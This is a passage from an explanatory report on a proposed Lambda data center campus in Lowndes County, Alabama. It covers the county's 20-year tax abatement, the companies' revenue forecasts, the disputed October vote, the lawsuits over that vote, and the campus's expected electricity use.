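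Besides the sight-line modeling, Lambda has promised setbacks and buffers. Gallagher described these as meant to protect neighboring properties, without mentioning the trail. They could still work well for the campsite, because on flat ground an unbroken row of trees as tall as the buildings would hide them from anyone standing at the farm. Hiding the campus from the highway would be harder, because traffic needs an entrance and transmission lines rise above the trees. The Mants family objects to having the campus there at all, so no buffer would resolve their objection.

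### What the trail's status protects

National Historic Trail status gives nearby private land almost no protection. Congress created this trail in 1996 along 54 miles of city streets and U.S. 80. The National Park Service administers it and works with state and local governments to preserve historic sites on the route. The agency can put up signs, run visitor centers and make voluntary agreements with landowners, but it cannot prohibit construction on neighboring private land.

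The Gardner farm was also listed on the National Register of Historic Places in 2023. The listing doesn't restrict private owners either, and it covers the farm, not the land half a mile away. Both kinds of recognition matter mainly when a federal agency is involved. Under the National Historic Preservation Act, an agency that funds or permits a project must first consider its effects on historic places and consult the people concerned, but it can still approve the project.

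The most likely trigger for federal review of Project Red Clay is a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which a builder needs before filling certain streams and wetlands. The Corps might review only the area around the fill rather than the whole campus, and Lambda could avoid the permit by building around those streams and wetlands. State stormwater and air permits would not normally count as federal action. Opponents who hope to use the trail's status can watch the public notices of the Corps' Mobile District, which covers the county.

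A state law could go further. Everett reported on October 1, citing unnamed sources, that at least one Alabama lawmaker was preparing a bill to make it illegal to build a data center near the trail. The report didn't include a sponsor's name or the distance from the trail the ban would cover. A ban within a quarter of a mile of the highway might only push the buildings back, while a ban within two miles would probably rule out the whole site. The bill would also have to cover projects already under way, which Lambda could challenge in court if it had begun to build. Lawmakers can file bills before the session opens, and the legislature posts them on its website.

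## The tax break and what the county would receive

Lowndes County had no zoning power, so it had little to bargain with except its taxes. The companies behind Project Red Clay forecast that the county, its schools and the state would collect $3.4 billion from the campus through 2049, even with the 20-year abatement.

### What a county may give up

Alabama's Tax Incentive Reform Act of 1992, Chapter 9B of the state's tax code, sets the rules for these tax breaks. The Alabama Department of Revenue's *Chapter 9B Abatements* explains which taxes a county may reduce or cancel for a qualifying project. The relevant ones here are the property tax and the sales tax on purchases for the project. A county cannot reduce or cancel local taxes earmarked for schools. The state also keeps a small part of its own taxes, including 0.75 percentage points of its 4% general sales tax.

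A county can give up the state's share of the property tax as well as its own. For most projects, the governor has to agree before the state loses its share beyond the tenth year. For data centers, the department seems to require only the local vote even after the tenth year. If so, three commissioners in a county of 9,359 people could give up state revenue for two decades.

Data centers can also get longer abatements than other industries. A data center that invests more than $200 million within ten years qualifies for 20 years, and one that goes on to pass $400 million within 20 years qualifies for 30. The 30-year limit goes back to a proposal in LegiScan's *Alabama 2012 SB167 Introduced* (2012), which also lowered the number of jobs a data center had to create. The $400 million threshold is about 1% of Lambda's estimate for Project Red Clay.

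In April 2026 Governor Kay Ivey signed HB399, which cuts the standard maximum length of tax abatements from 30 years to 20 for those granted on or after January 1, 2027. A company can still get ten more years if it meets investment requirements and signs a binding agreement. Two state departments and the local government would have to approve that agreement, Blevins reported. A supporter of the bill told the Senate that Alabama should not give data centers "a sweetheart deal" but should stay comparable with surrounding states, according to Alabama Political Reporter (2026).

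The new law also seems to make large data centers pay some state taxes that a county could previously abate. A committee version of the companion bill, published by the Alabama Legislature, covers state sales tax on building materials, power equipment, backup generators and batteries. Alabama Political Reporter wrote that the final law mirrors the committee's version. The summary in LegiScan's *AL HB399* (2026) mentions the collection of "certain taxes on purchases".

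This gave Cloverleaf a reason to want a vote before the end of the year, even though it asked for only 20 years. If Lambda buys $5 billion of these materials and equipment, and the October abatement halves the 3.25 percentage points of state sales tax that a county may abate, Lambda would save about $81 million. It would probably lose that saving if a judge voided the October vote and the county granted a new abatement in 2027.

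### The terms approved in October

The commission approved the tax abatement and the development agreement in a single motion. The 50% figure for the discount comes from Adrian Johnson, who told the commission on October 9 that Cloverleaf wanted half off "all ad valorem taxes" and half off the sales taxes on construction and equipment, Everett reported.

Johnson's "all" cannot be literally true, because the county has no power to abate school taxes. Cloverleaf's own forecast is consistent with that rule. Under the forecast, schools would receive about $70 million of the $124 million a year in local tax, or 56%. If the county halves only the other taxes, the remaining $54 million would be $108 million without the abatement, and the schools' $70 million would be 39% of the total. Comparing that 39% with the schools' share of the county's actual tax rates would be a quick way to check whether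 the abatement is 50%.

The commission could have granted a larger tax break, since the law allowed abatements of up to 30 years and lets a county cancel the eligible taxes entirely rather than halve them. In May the commission's chairman, Charlie King Jr., had pledged to oppose any 30-year abatement for a data center.

The abatement agreement should clarify most of the terms. Under state rules, it should include the name of the company receiving the abatement, an estimated amount for each type of tax, and good-faith projections of investment, jobs and payroll. The company has 90 days, until January 11, 2027, to send the agreement and its application to the Alabama Department of Revenue. Residents can ask the county or the department for the documents.

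Everett wrote that the abatement lasts until 2046, 20 years from the vote, but it could end later. Under state rules, the property tax abatement begins when the company owns the property or puts it into service, or on a date set in the agreement. If it begins when the first buildings open in late 2028, it would run until late 2048.

It is also unclear whether the abatement covers replacement chips. The version of the law in Justia's *2022 Code of Alabama* (2022) applies a data center's property tax abatement to equipment acquired "at any time" during the abatement period, which seems to include replacement chips. But the Alabama Administrative Code excludes replacement equipment from what counts as a "major addition" to a data center. A statute normally prevails over a rule, so Lambda's argument that the chips are covered is probably stronger than the county's argument that they aren't.

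Another state rule could bring Lambda back to the commission for an amendment, which would give a future commission bargaining power. The value of the abated property may not exceed the approved investment by more than 10% unless the parties amend the abatement agreement. If that agreement approves $33.1 billion, the limit is about $36.4 billion, and Lambda could pass it when it first replaces the chips. If it approves only $16 billion, the investment target in the development agreement, Lambda could reach the limit before it finishes the campus.

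### How the agreement binds Lambda

Cloverleaf's chief executive, David Berry, said the agreement "locks in" how the project will be built and what its economic benefits will be. The claim about construction is easier to believe than the one about economic benefits. Cloverleaf says the agreement's standards carry over to Lambda. Contracts usually ensure this by requiring any buyer to accept the obligations in writing before it can take over the agreement's benefits. Under state rules, a new owner receives only the remainder of an existing abatement, so Lambda needs the October agreement to get the tax break, and the county can insist that it take on the duties too.

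The economic benefits are less secure. The agreement requires only "commercially reasonable" efforts to reach its investment target, and the project would have to fail almost completely to miss the state's own requirements. A 20-year abatement requires more than $200 million of investment, or 0.6% of Lambda's estimate. The definition of a data processing center in Justia's *2023 Code of Alabama* (2023) requires at least 20 new jobs, less than a tenth of the 225 Lambda expects. The property tax abatement also ends if the property goes unused for six months in a row, but a campus with one building in use and three empty lots might well satisfy that rule.

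Some incentive agreements include a clawback, which makes a company repay its tax break if it misses its targets. News coverage of the Lowndes County agreement doesn't mention one. A clawback matters less here than it would for a cash grant, since Lambda saves tax only on what it builds and buys. If it built a quarter of the campus, it would get roughly a quarter of the tax break. But the county would also get only about a quarter of the revenue, and the neighbors would still live beside an industrial site.

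### The revenue forecasts

Cloverleaf and Lambda have published yearly averages and long-term totals that seem to disagree. In October, Cloverleaf forecast $124 million a year in local tax and about $2.85 billion "over 20 years", but 20 years at $124 million comes to $2.48 billion. The two figures match over 23 years, the number of years from 2027 through 2049.

| Forecast | Yearly average | Over 20 years | Over 23 years | Published total |
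|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local tax, including schools | $124 million | $2.48 billion | $2.85 billion | $2.8–2.85 billion |
| Schools alone | $70 million | $1.40 billion | $1.61 billion | More than $1.6 billion |
| State tax | $25 million | $0.50 billion | $0.58 billion | About $0.6 billion, by subtraction |
| State and local tax together | $149 million | $2.98 billion | $3.43 billion | $3.4 billion |

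The averages therefore include the construction years, when there will be little property to tax. They probably also include a year or more after the abatement ends, when Lambda would pay in full.

Everett attributed the $2.8 billion and $1.6 billion totals to the county's economic development commission, so the commission and both companies seem to have used the same forecast. All three wanted the project approved. They have not publicly explained how much property they expect Lambda to own each year or how quickly they expect it to lose value, and these assumptions largely determine the totals.

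According to Gallagher, Lambda's announcement put the money for schools at about $63,000 per student each year, which implies about 1,100 students. The per-student amount is roughly twice what New York, the highest-spending state, spends. The district's superintendent, Samita Jeter, said the money could improve buildings, expand career education and help attract qualified teachers.

The net gain for schools would be somewhat smaller. Alabama expects each school district to contribute the equivalent of 10 mills of local property tax before it receives state aid, so a large increase in the tax base would reduce that aid. Cloverleaf said the new money would be about nine times current annual school funding, which implies that current funding is about $7.8 million. Even if the district lost that much in state aid, it would still gain about $62 million a year.

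Another Alabama data center has a similar forecast relative to its size. Everett (2026), in *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center*, reported an expected $270 million over 20 years, including $131.5 million for schools. That is $84 million for every $1 billion of investment, compared with $86 million over 23 years in Lowndes County. The similarity suggests that Cloverleaf's forecast is normal for the industry, though the industry's forecasts could be wrong.

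The forecast of local taxes from Project Sail, a comparable campus in Georgia, fell from more than $1 billion a year to about $100 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026). Even the lower figure is nearly $6 million a year for every $1 billion of investment, compared with less than $4 million in Lowndes County. Some difference is expected because Georgia taxes business property on 40% of its value and Alabama on 20%. Unlike the first forecast for Project Sail, Cloverleaf's is not an obvious exaggeration.

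### Ten years of tax on $1 billion of equipment

An example shows how much depends on chips losing value. Alabama assesses business property at 20% of its market value. State and local tax rates then apply to that assessed value, as Area Development (2014) explains. The rates are in mills, and one mill is $1 of tax for every $1,000 of assessed value.

Suppose the local rate is 30 mills, with 12 going to schools and 18 to everything else. The 30 mills is a round figure for illustration, and the county's revenue office can supply the actual rates. The split roughly matches the one in Cloverleaf's forecast. The abatement cuts the 18 mills to 9, so Lambda would pay 21 mills in total. Suppose also that $1 billion of equipment loses a fifth of its original value each year until it reaches 10% of that value, then stays there.

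| Year | Market value | Assessed value | Local tax without abatement | Local tax with abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 million | $160 million | $4.8 million | $3.4 million |
| 2 | $600 million | $120 million | $3.6 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 | $400 million | $80 million | $2.4 million | $1.7 million |
| 4 | $200 million | $40 million | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 5–10, each year | $100 million | $20 million | $0.6 million | $0.4 million |
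| Ten-year total | | | $15.6 million | $10.9 million |

The abatement costs local government $4.7 million over the ten years, none of it from schools. The equipment's loss of value reduces tax revenue by much more. If the equipment kept its full value, the tax would be $42 million even with the abatement.

The same assumptions allow a rough check of the forecast for the whole campus. This check assumes that $9 billion of the $33.1 billion is spent on buildings and power systems that keep their value, and the other $24 billion on equipment that isn't replaced. The buildings and power systems would produce about $38 million a year, and the equipment would produce an average of $26 million a year over the first ten years. The total of $64 million is about half the forecast.

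Higher tax rates, slower depreciation or local sales tax on the purchases could make up some of the difference. But the forecast very probably assumes that Lambda will keep buying new chips. Mike Bodker, treasurer of a local development authority in Atlanta, made the same assumption about a data center for the social media company X. He argued that such equipment "gets refreshed", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and governments can then tax the new equipment. If Lambda bought fewer new chips than the forecast assumes, the county would receive less revenue than expected, even if everyone kept their promises.

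By the end of each year, the company must give the county assessor an itemized list of its abated property as of October 1. The state revenue department supervises the valuation, so the county would have limited room to value the property too low or too high.

### What the abatement is worth

Estimates of the taxes given up range from $2 billion to more than $2.7 billion. Everett used $2 billion on October 1, before the formal request, and calculated that this was more than $213,000 for each resident of a county where a quarter of the people live in poverty. Johnson said $2.4 billion on October 9. Walter reported an estimate from one of the two lawsuits of more than $2.7 billion in state and local taxes. The figure is misprinted as "$2.7 million" in the summary line of Walter's article.

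The companies' forecast implies a lower figure. Of the $3.4 billion in forecast revenue, $1.6 billion would go to schools, leaving $1.8 billion. A government that halves a tax gives up as much as it still collects, so if the abatement halves every eligible tax and does not reduce school taxes, the loss would be at most $1.8 billion. The true loss would be lower, because some of the $1.8 billion comes from taxes the county cannot abate or from years after the abatement ends.

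Johnson's figure may mistakenly include school taxes. Under Cloverleaf's forecast, half of all local taxes, including school taxes, would come to about $2.48 billion over 20 years, close to his $2.4 billion. The $2.7 billion in the lawsuit is harder to explain. If it comes from Cloverleaf's application, the abatement may exceed 50%, or the application may be based on more taxable property than the revenue forecast. The tax-by-tax estimate in the abatement agreement should show which is right.

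A loss of $1.8 billion would be about 35% of the full tax bill, a somewhat larger discount than Microsoft received for a data center in Union City, Georgia. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the Microsoft project received a $75 million break and would still pay an estimated $198 million in new local taxes, which is a discount of about 27%.

### Whether the county needed to offer it

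The abatement was a good deal for the county if the campus would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because the county would receive 65% of a large tax bill instead of nothing. If Cloverleaf would have come anyway, the county gave up the other 35% unnecessarily.

Research generally finds that most projects would have gone ahead without incentives. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed about 30 studies in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives decide the location for 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them. A Georgia state audit found that about 70% of data center construction there would have happened without the state's sales tax exemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026).

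The other 30% still benefited Georgia's economy. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary Revised* (2025) credits the exemption with 8,505 construction-related jobs and 1,641 from operations, and finds that the economic growth was worth much more than the lost revenue. But the additional activity brought in only about $41.5 million in state tax in fiscal 2025, while Bloomberg Government reported that the exemption would cost the state an estimated $625 million in the next fiscal year.

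Lowndes County's offer can pay off even if the campus would probably have come without it, because the county would receive more in revenue than it gives up in taxes. With $3.4 billion in revenue and $1.8 billion in lost taxes, the state and county together break even if there is about a 35% chance that the campus would have gone to another state without the offer. If the lost taxes are $2.7 billion, the figure in the lawsuit, that chance would need to be about 44%. Local government alone would receive $2.85 billion and give up at most $1.25 billion, so it would break even at about 30%. Any costs to the neighbors would raise all three percentages.

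Several facts suggest that the campus might have come without the abatement. The transmission line was already there, and Prologis, the developer of Project Sail, said it chose its site in Georgia "primarily because of its proximity to existing power infrastructure". Cloverleaf was also assembling land well before it asked for a tax break, and in May it wrote that it had not requested any incentives from the commission. The $1.8 billion in savings is also small compared with what a full campus could earn. At the price of Lambda's reported contract with Anthropic, $35 billion for about 350 MW, a gigawatt would bring in $100 billion over the life of the contract, and the savings would be less than 2% of that.

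However, Cloverleaf had good reason to expect an abatement when it bought or optioned the land, since Alabama has offered them to data centers for years, so its early spending doesn't prove that it would have stayed after a refusal. Lambda's revenue is not profit, and a company that needs to borrow heavily may care a lot about $1.8 billion. The biggest difference from the Georgia audit is that a company can leave a county much more easily than a state. Cloverleaf could have looked for a similar transmission line in a nearby county with a friendlier commission, and Alabama would still have had the data center.

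For these reasons, the chance that the abatement was decisive is probably higher than 30%, though not by enough to make the county's decision obvious. The county might also have done better with a smaller discount. The commission approved the request four days after it arrived, which left little time to find out whether Cloverleaf would have accepted 25%.

Future developers may have less bargaining power, because a threat to build elsewhere is less convincing if other states are also becoming less generous. Bloomberg Government counted more than a dozen states that were curtailing or rewriting their sales tax exemptions for data centers. Senator Tommy Tuberville, while running for governor of Alabama, wrote that companies coming to the state should "pay full price".

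### Jobs and the plan for the money

The 225 permanent jobs are a small part of the benefit. At Project Sail, Prologis expects to pay 270 full-time workers a total of $23 million a year, or about $85,000 each. At that rate, the jobs at Project Red Clay would pay about $19 million a year, less than a sixth of the forecast local tax revenue. Many of the workers could live in Montgomery, a few miles away. Lambda said only that it would consider local residents and contractors. The $1.8 billion abatement would come to $8 million per permanent job if jobs were its only purpose.

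What residents gain therefore depends mostly on how local officials spend the tax money. The resolution that the commission tabled in late November included a plan for the county's share, which is separate from the schools' money. The first $5 million each year would go into the ordinary budget, partly to make up for the closing of the SABIC plastics plant. The county would put the rest into an investment fund until the fund reached $300 million, and could then spend only the fund's income. County employees would get raises of 10% to 20%.

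The plan has no force for now, and the commission separately approved a 5% raise for employees, as Everett reported.

Saving most of the money would make sense because the revenue could be very high just after Lambda installs new chips and much lower a few years later. If the county received all of the $54 million a year that doesn't go to schools, it could save $49 million a year and build a $300 million fund in a little over six years. At a 4% return, the fund would then provide $12 million a year, even if the data center closed.

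The fund and 23 years of $5 million payments add up to $415 million, so the plan as reported covers only about a third of the $1.25 billion that local government outside the schools would receive. A later commission would have to decide what to do with the rest.

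## The county votes and the lawsuits

Commissioners argued for six months over a tax abatement for Project Red Clay before Cloverleaf requested one. In April 2026, Commissioner Dickson Farrior moved to deny any abatement, but the motion failed. Yellowhammer News reported that Robert Harris said the commission should wait for a formal request. Cloverleaf submitted its request in October, and Harris moved to approve it four days later.

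### From the town hall to the petition

On April 28 residents packed the commission's chamber in Hayneville, the county seat, and spoke against the project for hours. According to Black Belt News Network, cattle farmer Bradfield Evans asked for an independent environmental study and warned that a substation and another data center would follow. A pastor told the commissioners, "Not everything that is profitable is righteous." One resident asked how the data center differed from a solar project that the commission had rejected two years earlier. The county had no zoning power then either, so the commission presumably rejected the solar project by refusing it a tax break. Residents therefore had some reason to hope that refusing a tax break would also stop the data center.

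Thomas Ellis, the chairman of the economic development commission, defended the project. He had volunteered there for 15 years and said he did so out of responsibility "to my county, to my kids." He admitted he did not know much about data centers but said he was learning. When a resident asked the commissioners whether they supported the project, only Farrior answered, and he was against it.

Supporters talked mainly about how the county could use the tax revenue. In October, Ellis said it would help "support our schools, fund essential services" and improve residents' quality of life. Opponents talked about health, property values, farmland and the area's rural character. Both sides could be right, because the revenue would benefit the whole county while the people nearest the site would bear most of the noise and traffic.

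On May 26, Farrior again moved to deny any abatement. Charlie King Jr., the commission's chairman, voted against the motion. At the same meeting he pledged to oppose a 30-year abatement, a pledge that did not cover the 20-year one he voted for in October. Rev. Tom Gardner, who owns a few acres on the edge of the site, told commissioners that he had heard his property would gain value but had since read the opposite. Blevins reported that Gardner then visited seven nearby churches to ask their pastors to send people to Cloverleaf's open house. A petition against the project passed 1,000 signatures that month, equal to more than a tenth of the county's population, though some signers may live elsewhere.

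Cloverleaf held the open house in June, in the cafeteria of a middle school that had recently closed. The closure illustrated why the promised tax money appealed to some people. The company said it wanted to hear from residents, but Inside Climate News described its representatives as on the defensive for much of the evening. About a week later, an online petition, *Reject Project Red Clay on Alabama's Sacred Civil Rights Ground*, asked Cloverleaf to withdraw, citing the company's statement that it would not work where it was unwelcome.

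The commission tabled Farrior's proposal to limit any abatement to the eventual owner-operator on June 8 and June 22, then rejected it in July. By late August, NRDC and the Southern Environmental Law Center had asked the commission for all its records on the project under Alabama's Open Records Act. On August 24, Protect Lowndes County presented a petition that more than 350 residents had signed within a few days. The signers asked the commission to release those records, name the companies involved and publish data on water, energy, wastewater and jobs, according to NRDC. John Urquhart, who lives on 230 acres next to the site, read the petition aloud. At least 150 residents came to the courthouse that evening, Alabama Reflector reported, but the commissioners said they had nothing to share.

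### The vote on October 13

The commission received Cloverleaf's formal request on Friday, October 9. The economic development commission recommended approval the same day, and residents spoke against the project at a special meeting of the county commission. King, who chaired the county commission when it approved the deal, is also vice chairman of the economic development commission.

The county commission met again on the morning of Tuesday, October 13. County Attorney Prince Chestnut opened by warning that time was short because the circuit court needed the courtroom. The commissioners voted unanimously to hold a special meeting on the proposal on October 20. Minutes later, Harris moved to approve the development agreement and the tax abatement immediately. When residents tried to speak, King asked them not to hold up the commission, which had 15 minutes left. Harris, King and Fletcher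 Hayes voted yes, and Farrior and Joseph Barganier voted no. King then adjourned the meeting, Everett reported.

Harris had already lost the Democratic primary on May 19 to Clifford "Cee" Jackson, who won 55% to 29.5% and had no opponent in the November election. Harris's term ended on November 10, about a month after Cloverleaf made its request, and the majority that had approved the request ended with it.

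Cloverleaf wanted a vote in the fall because of that deadline, but the deadline did not require the commissioners to vote as early as October 13. Harris would still have been in office on October 20, and the same three commissioners could have approved the deal then, after hearing from residents. By voting a week earlier, they gave their opponents grounds for a lawsuit.

As of the morning of October 20, the special meeting was still scheduled, according to Everett (2026) in *John Wahl calls for transparency and local control*. A second vote there, with proper notice, might have corrected any fault in the first. Later reports mention only the October 13 vote. Criticism had spread beyond the county by then. Walter (2026) reported in *Tax break for Lowndes County data center draws backlash* that advocates said the vote left residents without answers about the project's impacts.

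### The new majority

Jackson took office in November and told WSFA, a Montgomery television station, that he opposes putting data centers in rural places like the Burkville site. In the week of November 23, he, Farrior and Barganier twice outvoted King and Hayes.

King moved to approve a resolution reaffirming the county's support for Project Red Clay, but the new majority tabled it. That set the resolution aside without rejecting it, so King could bring it back. On Jackson's motion, the same three commissioners also removed all funding for the economic development commission from the 2026-27 budget. Jackson said that body "no longer represents the interest of" the county commission. His motion also directs the return of money the county had appropriated to it to the general fund.

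Everett noted that the commission did not vote on the tax abatement or the development agreement, so the October approval still stands. The next regular meeting is December 14 at 6 p.m. Everett's report lists no agenda for it. The commission could vote on Project Red Clay even if a published agenda omitted it, because Alabama law lets a public body take up additional matters at a meeting.

### Who is suing and what they want

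Two groups of opponents have sued the county commission. Two residents near the site filed one suit (McDonald, 2026, *Lowndes Co. Commission sued over data center project approval*). Two organizations filed the other on November 3, the day of the general election (Walter).

| | The neighbors' lawsuit | The organizations' lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | By October 20 | November 3 |
| Plaintiffs | Two residents with homes near the site | Protect Lowndes County and the Alabama Rivers Alliance |
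| Lawyers | Arlene Richardson | Southern Environmental Law Center and NRDC |
| Laws cited | Open Meetings Act; Chapter 9B, the state's rules for tax abatements | Open Meetings Act; Open Records Act |
| Request to the court | Stop further action on the project until a judge decides whether the approval was legal | Invalidate the tax breaks |

The organizations allege that the commission led residents to expect a decision on October 20 and then made it a week early. They also allege that commissioners discussed the project without using their microphones, so the audience could not hear, and cut off speakers who opposed the tax breaks. Adrian Johnson, the judge who lives beside the site, said the group was suing because residents "have a right to be heard". Todd Gleason, an NRDC lawyer, described the case as about fair process "regardless of where people stand" on the project.

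Richardson said her clients' case wasn't "absolutely cut and dry" but that there was a good chance a judge would find the approval invalid.

The commission has said little in its defense, and Chestnut did not respond to Walter's request for comment. Neither report names Cloverleaf or Lambda as a defendant or includes a reply from them. Lambda still announced the campus the day after the organizations sued. Both companies could ask to join the cases, since a ruling could cancel an agreement they depend on.

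Both lawsuits were still pending at the end of November. Circuit Judge Cleveland Poole had recused himself from the neighbors' case, so it needed a new judge. McDonald's report gives no reason for the recusal. Johnson is a district judge and a member of one of the groups that sued, so other local judges may also have to step aside.

### When an Alabama court can void a vote

A court may void a decision made at a meeting that violated the Open Meetings Act only if someone sues within 21 days of the decision becoming public, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *To set aside decision*. The neighbors sued within a week of the vote and the organizations on the 21st day after it, so both met the deadline. It is now too late for anyone else to ask a court to void the vote. Counsel Stack's *Alabama Statutes § 36-25A-10* (2026) gives a general limit of 60 days for other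 claims under the act, starting when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the violation. For people who learned of the vote the day it happened, that period ends on December 12.

According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, plaintiffs must also show that the violation affected them personally and more than it affected the general public. People who live beside the site, or who tried to speak on October 13, should find this easier than the Alabama Rivers Alliance, a statewide group. Protect Lowndes County can cite the effect on members such as Johnson.

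Proving that the meeting was illegal is harder, because the commission has a good argument that it gave proper notice. Its other dates this year suggest that it normally meets on the second and fourth Mondays of the month, and October 12 was Columbus Day. State law lets a county commission move a regular meeting that falls on a holiday if it posts the new time and place at least five days ahead. According to Justia, a meeting scheduled this way counts as complying with the notice rules of the Open Meetings Act. The commission would have had to post the notice by October 8, the day before Cloverleaf's request arrived. A notice posted on time would probably not have mentioned the request, but this rule requires only a time and place.

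The plaintiffs can reply that a properly announced meeting may still mislead people. This argument depends on what residents heard and when. If commissioners first mentioned October 20 a few minutes before the vote, only people in the room could have relied on it, for example by leaving early or saving their comments. If commissioners had already given the date on October 9, many more people might have stayed home on October 13 because of it. The minutes or a recording of the October 9 meeting could show whether commissioners gave the date then.

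The complaint about speakers is weaker, at least under this law. The act guarantees a right to attend meetings but not to address the officials, according to Ungovr, a website that summarizes open-government laws. The complaint about microphones is stronger, because the right to attend does little good if nobody in the audience can hear.

The commission's own rules could also matter. The act's section on parliamentary procedure, included in the Alabama League of Municipalities' *Open Meetings Act Online Reference Guide* (2024), generally requires public bodies to follow the rules they have adopted. Under common rules of procedure, a body that has just scheduled a matter for another day must reverse that decision before it can act on the matter. Whether this applies depends on which rules Lowndes County uses.

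Even if the plaintiffs prove a violation, the act lets the judge decide whether to void the vote. The judge can void it only if the violation was more than an honest mistake and if doing so would not unduly harm third parties who relied on the vote in good faith. Cloverleaf and Lambda would probably argue that they relied on it in this way, but that argument is not very strong so far. Lambda announced the project two weeks after news of the neighbors' lawsuit, so it had every chance to know that the approval was in dispute. The argument would become stronger if Lambda spent heavily on the site before a judge ruled, which gives the plaintiffs a good reason to seek an early injunction.

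Alabama courts use this power. In *Swindle v. Remington* (2019), the state supreme court upheld a decision to void rate increases that officials had discussed in an improper closed session. That violation was clearer than the one in Lowndes County, where the commissioners voted in front of an audience.

The claim under Chapter 9B is hard to judge because McDonald's report does not identify the step the commission allegedly missed. A county abatement takes effect only when the county's governing body adopts a resolution, according to the Alabama Department of Revenue. Harris's motion was to approve a resolution, so the commission probably met that requirement. A successful claim under the Open Records Act would normally lead to the release of documents, not the loss of the tax break. The documents could still be useful to residents, since they may include the project's forecasts and the companies'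 correspondence with officials.

Based on the reported facts, the commission is somewhat more likely to win than lose. The notice rules were loose enough to allow the sudden change of plan on October 13, though the change looks bad.

The law requires a preliminary hearing in these cases within 10 business days of the defendant's first response. The final order is due within 60 days after the hearing unless the court and all parties agree to take longer, according to Justia's *2021 Code of Alabama* (2021). If the commission responded to the organizations' lawsuit in early December, a ruling would be due by about mid-February 2027, in the quarter when Lambda hopes to start building. The search for a new judge could delay the ruling, and an appeal could add many months.

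### What the new commission can undo

When a court voids a vote because of a faulty meeting, officials can usually hold a proper meeting and vote the same way again. In Lowndes County, the new majority would probably refuse to repeat the vote. A procedural victory could therefore end the tax break, where before it might only have delayed it by a few weeks. The lawsuits are now far more important than they were when the neighbors filed theirs.

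The new commissioners can withdraw the county's support at any time, since a resolution of support is a political statement. Canceling a signed agreement is much harder because the U.S. Constitution limits the power of states and their local governments to break contracts, and Alabama's constitution has a similar rule. If the commission voted to cancel the abatement, Cloverleaf or Lambda could sue to enforce it or for damages. Even a small share of the disputed tax savings would be a large sum for this county.

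In August 2025, voters in Columbiana, a small Alabama city south of Birmingham, decisively voted out the mayor who had signed a confidentiality agreement with a data center developer. City officials now say they can do little about the expansion because the previous administration approved it, according to WBHM's *An Alabama Mayor Signed an NDA With a Data Center Developer*.

Lowndes County may have more room to back out than Columbiana. The agreements could contain a way out, such as a deadline or condition that the companies have not met. It is also possible that one or both sides have not signed. The October motion authorized the "execution and delivery" of the agreements, which means signing them and handing them over. King had four weeks to arrange this before Harris left, so he probably did, but only dated, signed copies would confirm it. Residents can request them from the county.

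The other reason is that the commission is the defendant in both lawsuits, and its new majority controls the defense. Farrior and Barganier voted against the decision the county's lawyer must defend, and Jackson opposes the project's location. The three could concede that the October meeting broke the law, or offer the plaintiffs a settlement that voids the vote. A judge would probably be wary of approving such a settlement without hearing from Cloverleaf and Lambda, because it would end their contract. But this route is safer for the county than breaking the contract directly, because a court would make the final decision.

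This may be why the new majority has not tried to repeal the abatement. Commissioners who expect a court to rule within months have little reason to risk a separate lawsuit from the companies. A public body in Alabama may discuss pending litigation with its lawyer in a closed session. If the commission holds such a session on December 14 and then votes publicly on a settlement or a new lawyer, that would suggest the majority has chosen this route.

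### Building without the tax break

Lambda could still build the campus if it lost the abatement, because the county has no zoning power to stop it. Losing up to about $1.8 billion in tax savings would hurt the company but probably would not end the project by itself. If Lambda built the full campus without the abatement, the county government would collect more than it would under the October deal, and the schools would receive about the same.

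The neighbors could end up worse off if a judge voids the whole vote. Harris's single motion covered both agreements, so the ruling would also void the development agreement, which sets standards for noise, water use, setbacks, lighting and backup generators. Lambda could then build without those obligations to the county. The organizations' lawsuit targets the tax breaks, and a judge might cancel only those and leave the development agreement in place. But Cloverleaf or Lambda could then argue that it accepted the standards in return for the tax breaks and should no longer have to meet them.

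The new majority could also negotiate a new abatement, since Lambda would still want the savings and might accept stricter standards or a smaller discount to get them. The state's stricter abatement rules would apply from January 2027, although Everett reported that Lowndes County qualifies for a waiver because it is struggling economically. The larger obstacle is political, since Jackson objects to the location and Farrior has opposed any abatement from the start.

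### What state politicians have promised

Both main candidates for governor in the November 3 election have sided with communities that have doubts about data centers. Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate and the favorite, promised "No more tax abatements. No more tax incentives" for data centers. "If your community says no, my answer is no," he wrote, as Everett reported. His Democratic opponent, former senator Doug Jones, supported Lowndes County residents who wanted to hold off on the project until they had more information, according to Alabama Daily News. The winner takes office in January 2027.

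John Wahl, the Republican nominee for lieutenant governor, said of the Lowndes County vote on October 20 that tax incentives "should never be a blank check." He called for more transparency and local control, and wanted developers to consider nearby homes, property rights, water and power when choosing a site. His campaign put the value of the abatement at $2.79 billion, citing publicly circulated project documents. Those documents are probably also the source of the $2.7 billion estimate in the organizations' lawsuit.

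Wahl said Alabama should keep welcoming investment, and he did not call on the commission to cancel the abatement. The lieutenant governor presides over the state Senate but has little executive power.

A governor also could not cancel the October agreement alone. The legislature could end abatements for future data centers, but a law revoking an existing one would face the same constitutional limits as a county vote. Tuberville's promise would matter most if a judge voided the October approval. Lambda would then need a new abatement from a commission whose majority opposes the project, and state law might no longer allow one.

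## Securing a gigawatt of electricity and deciding who pays

Lambda plans to buy electricity for the campus from Alabama Power, a Southern Company subsidiary with an effective monopoly in much of the state. The Alabama Public Service Commission (PSC), which regulates the utility's prices and contracts, still has to approve the arrangement.

### How much power the campus would use

A data center rarely draws its full capacity, because some servers sit idle and cooling needs change with the weather. If the average is 80% of capacity, a year's use comes to:

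- 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 80% ≈ 7,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh)
- 1.5 GW × 8,760 hours × 80% ≈ 10,500 GWh

Alabama Power sells roughly 50,000 GWh a year to homes and businesses, so this customer would add about 14% or 21% to its sales. The campus would add a smaller share, 8% to 13%, to the utility's peak demand of around 12,000 MW. Data centers can be good customers because they run through the night, when homes use little, and so help pay for power plants in hours when the plants would otherwise earn less.

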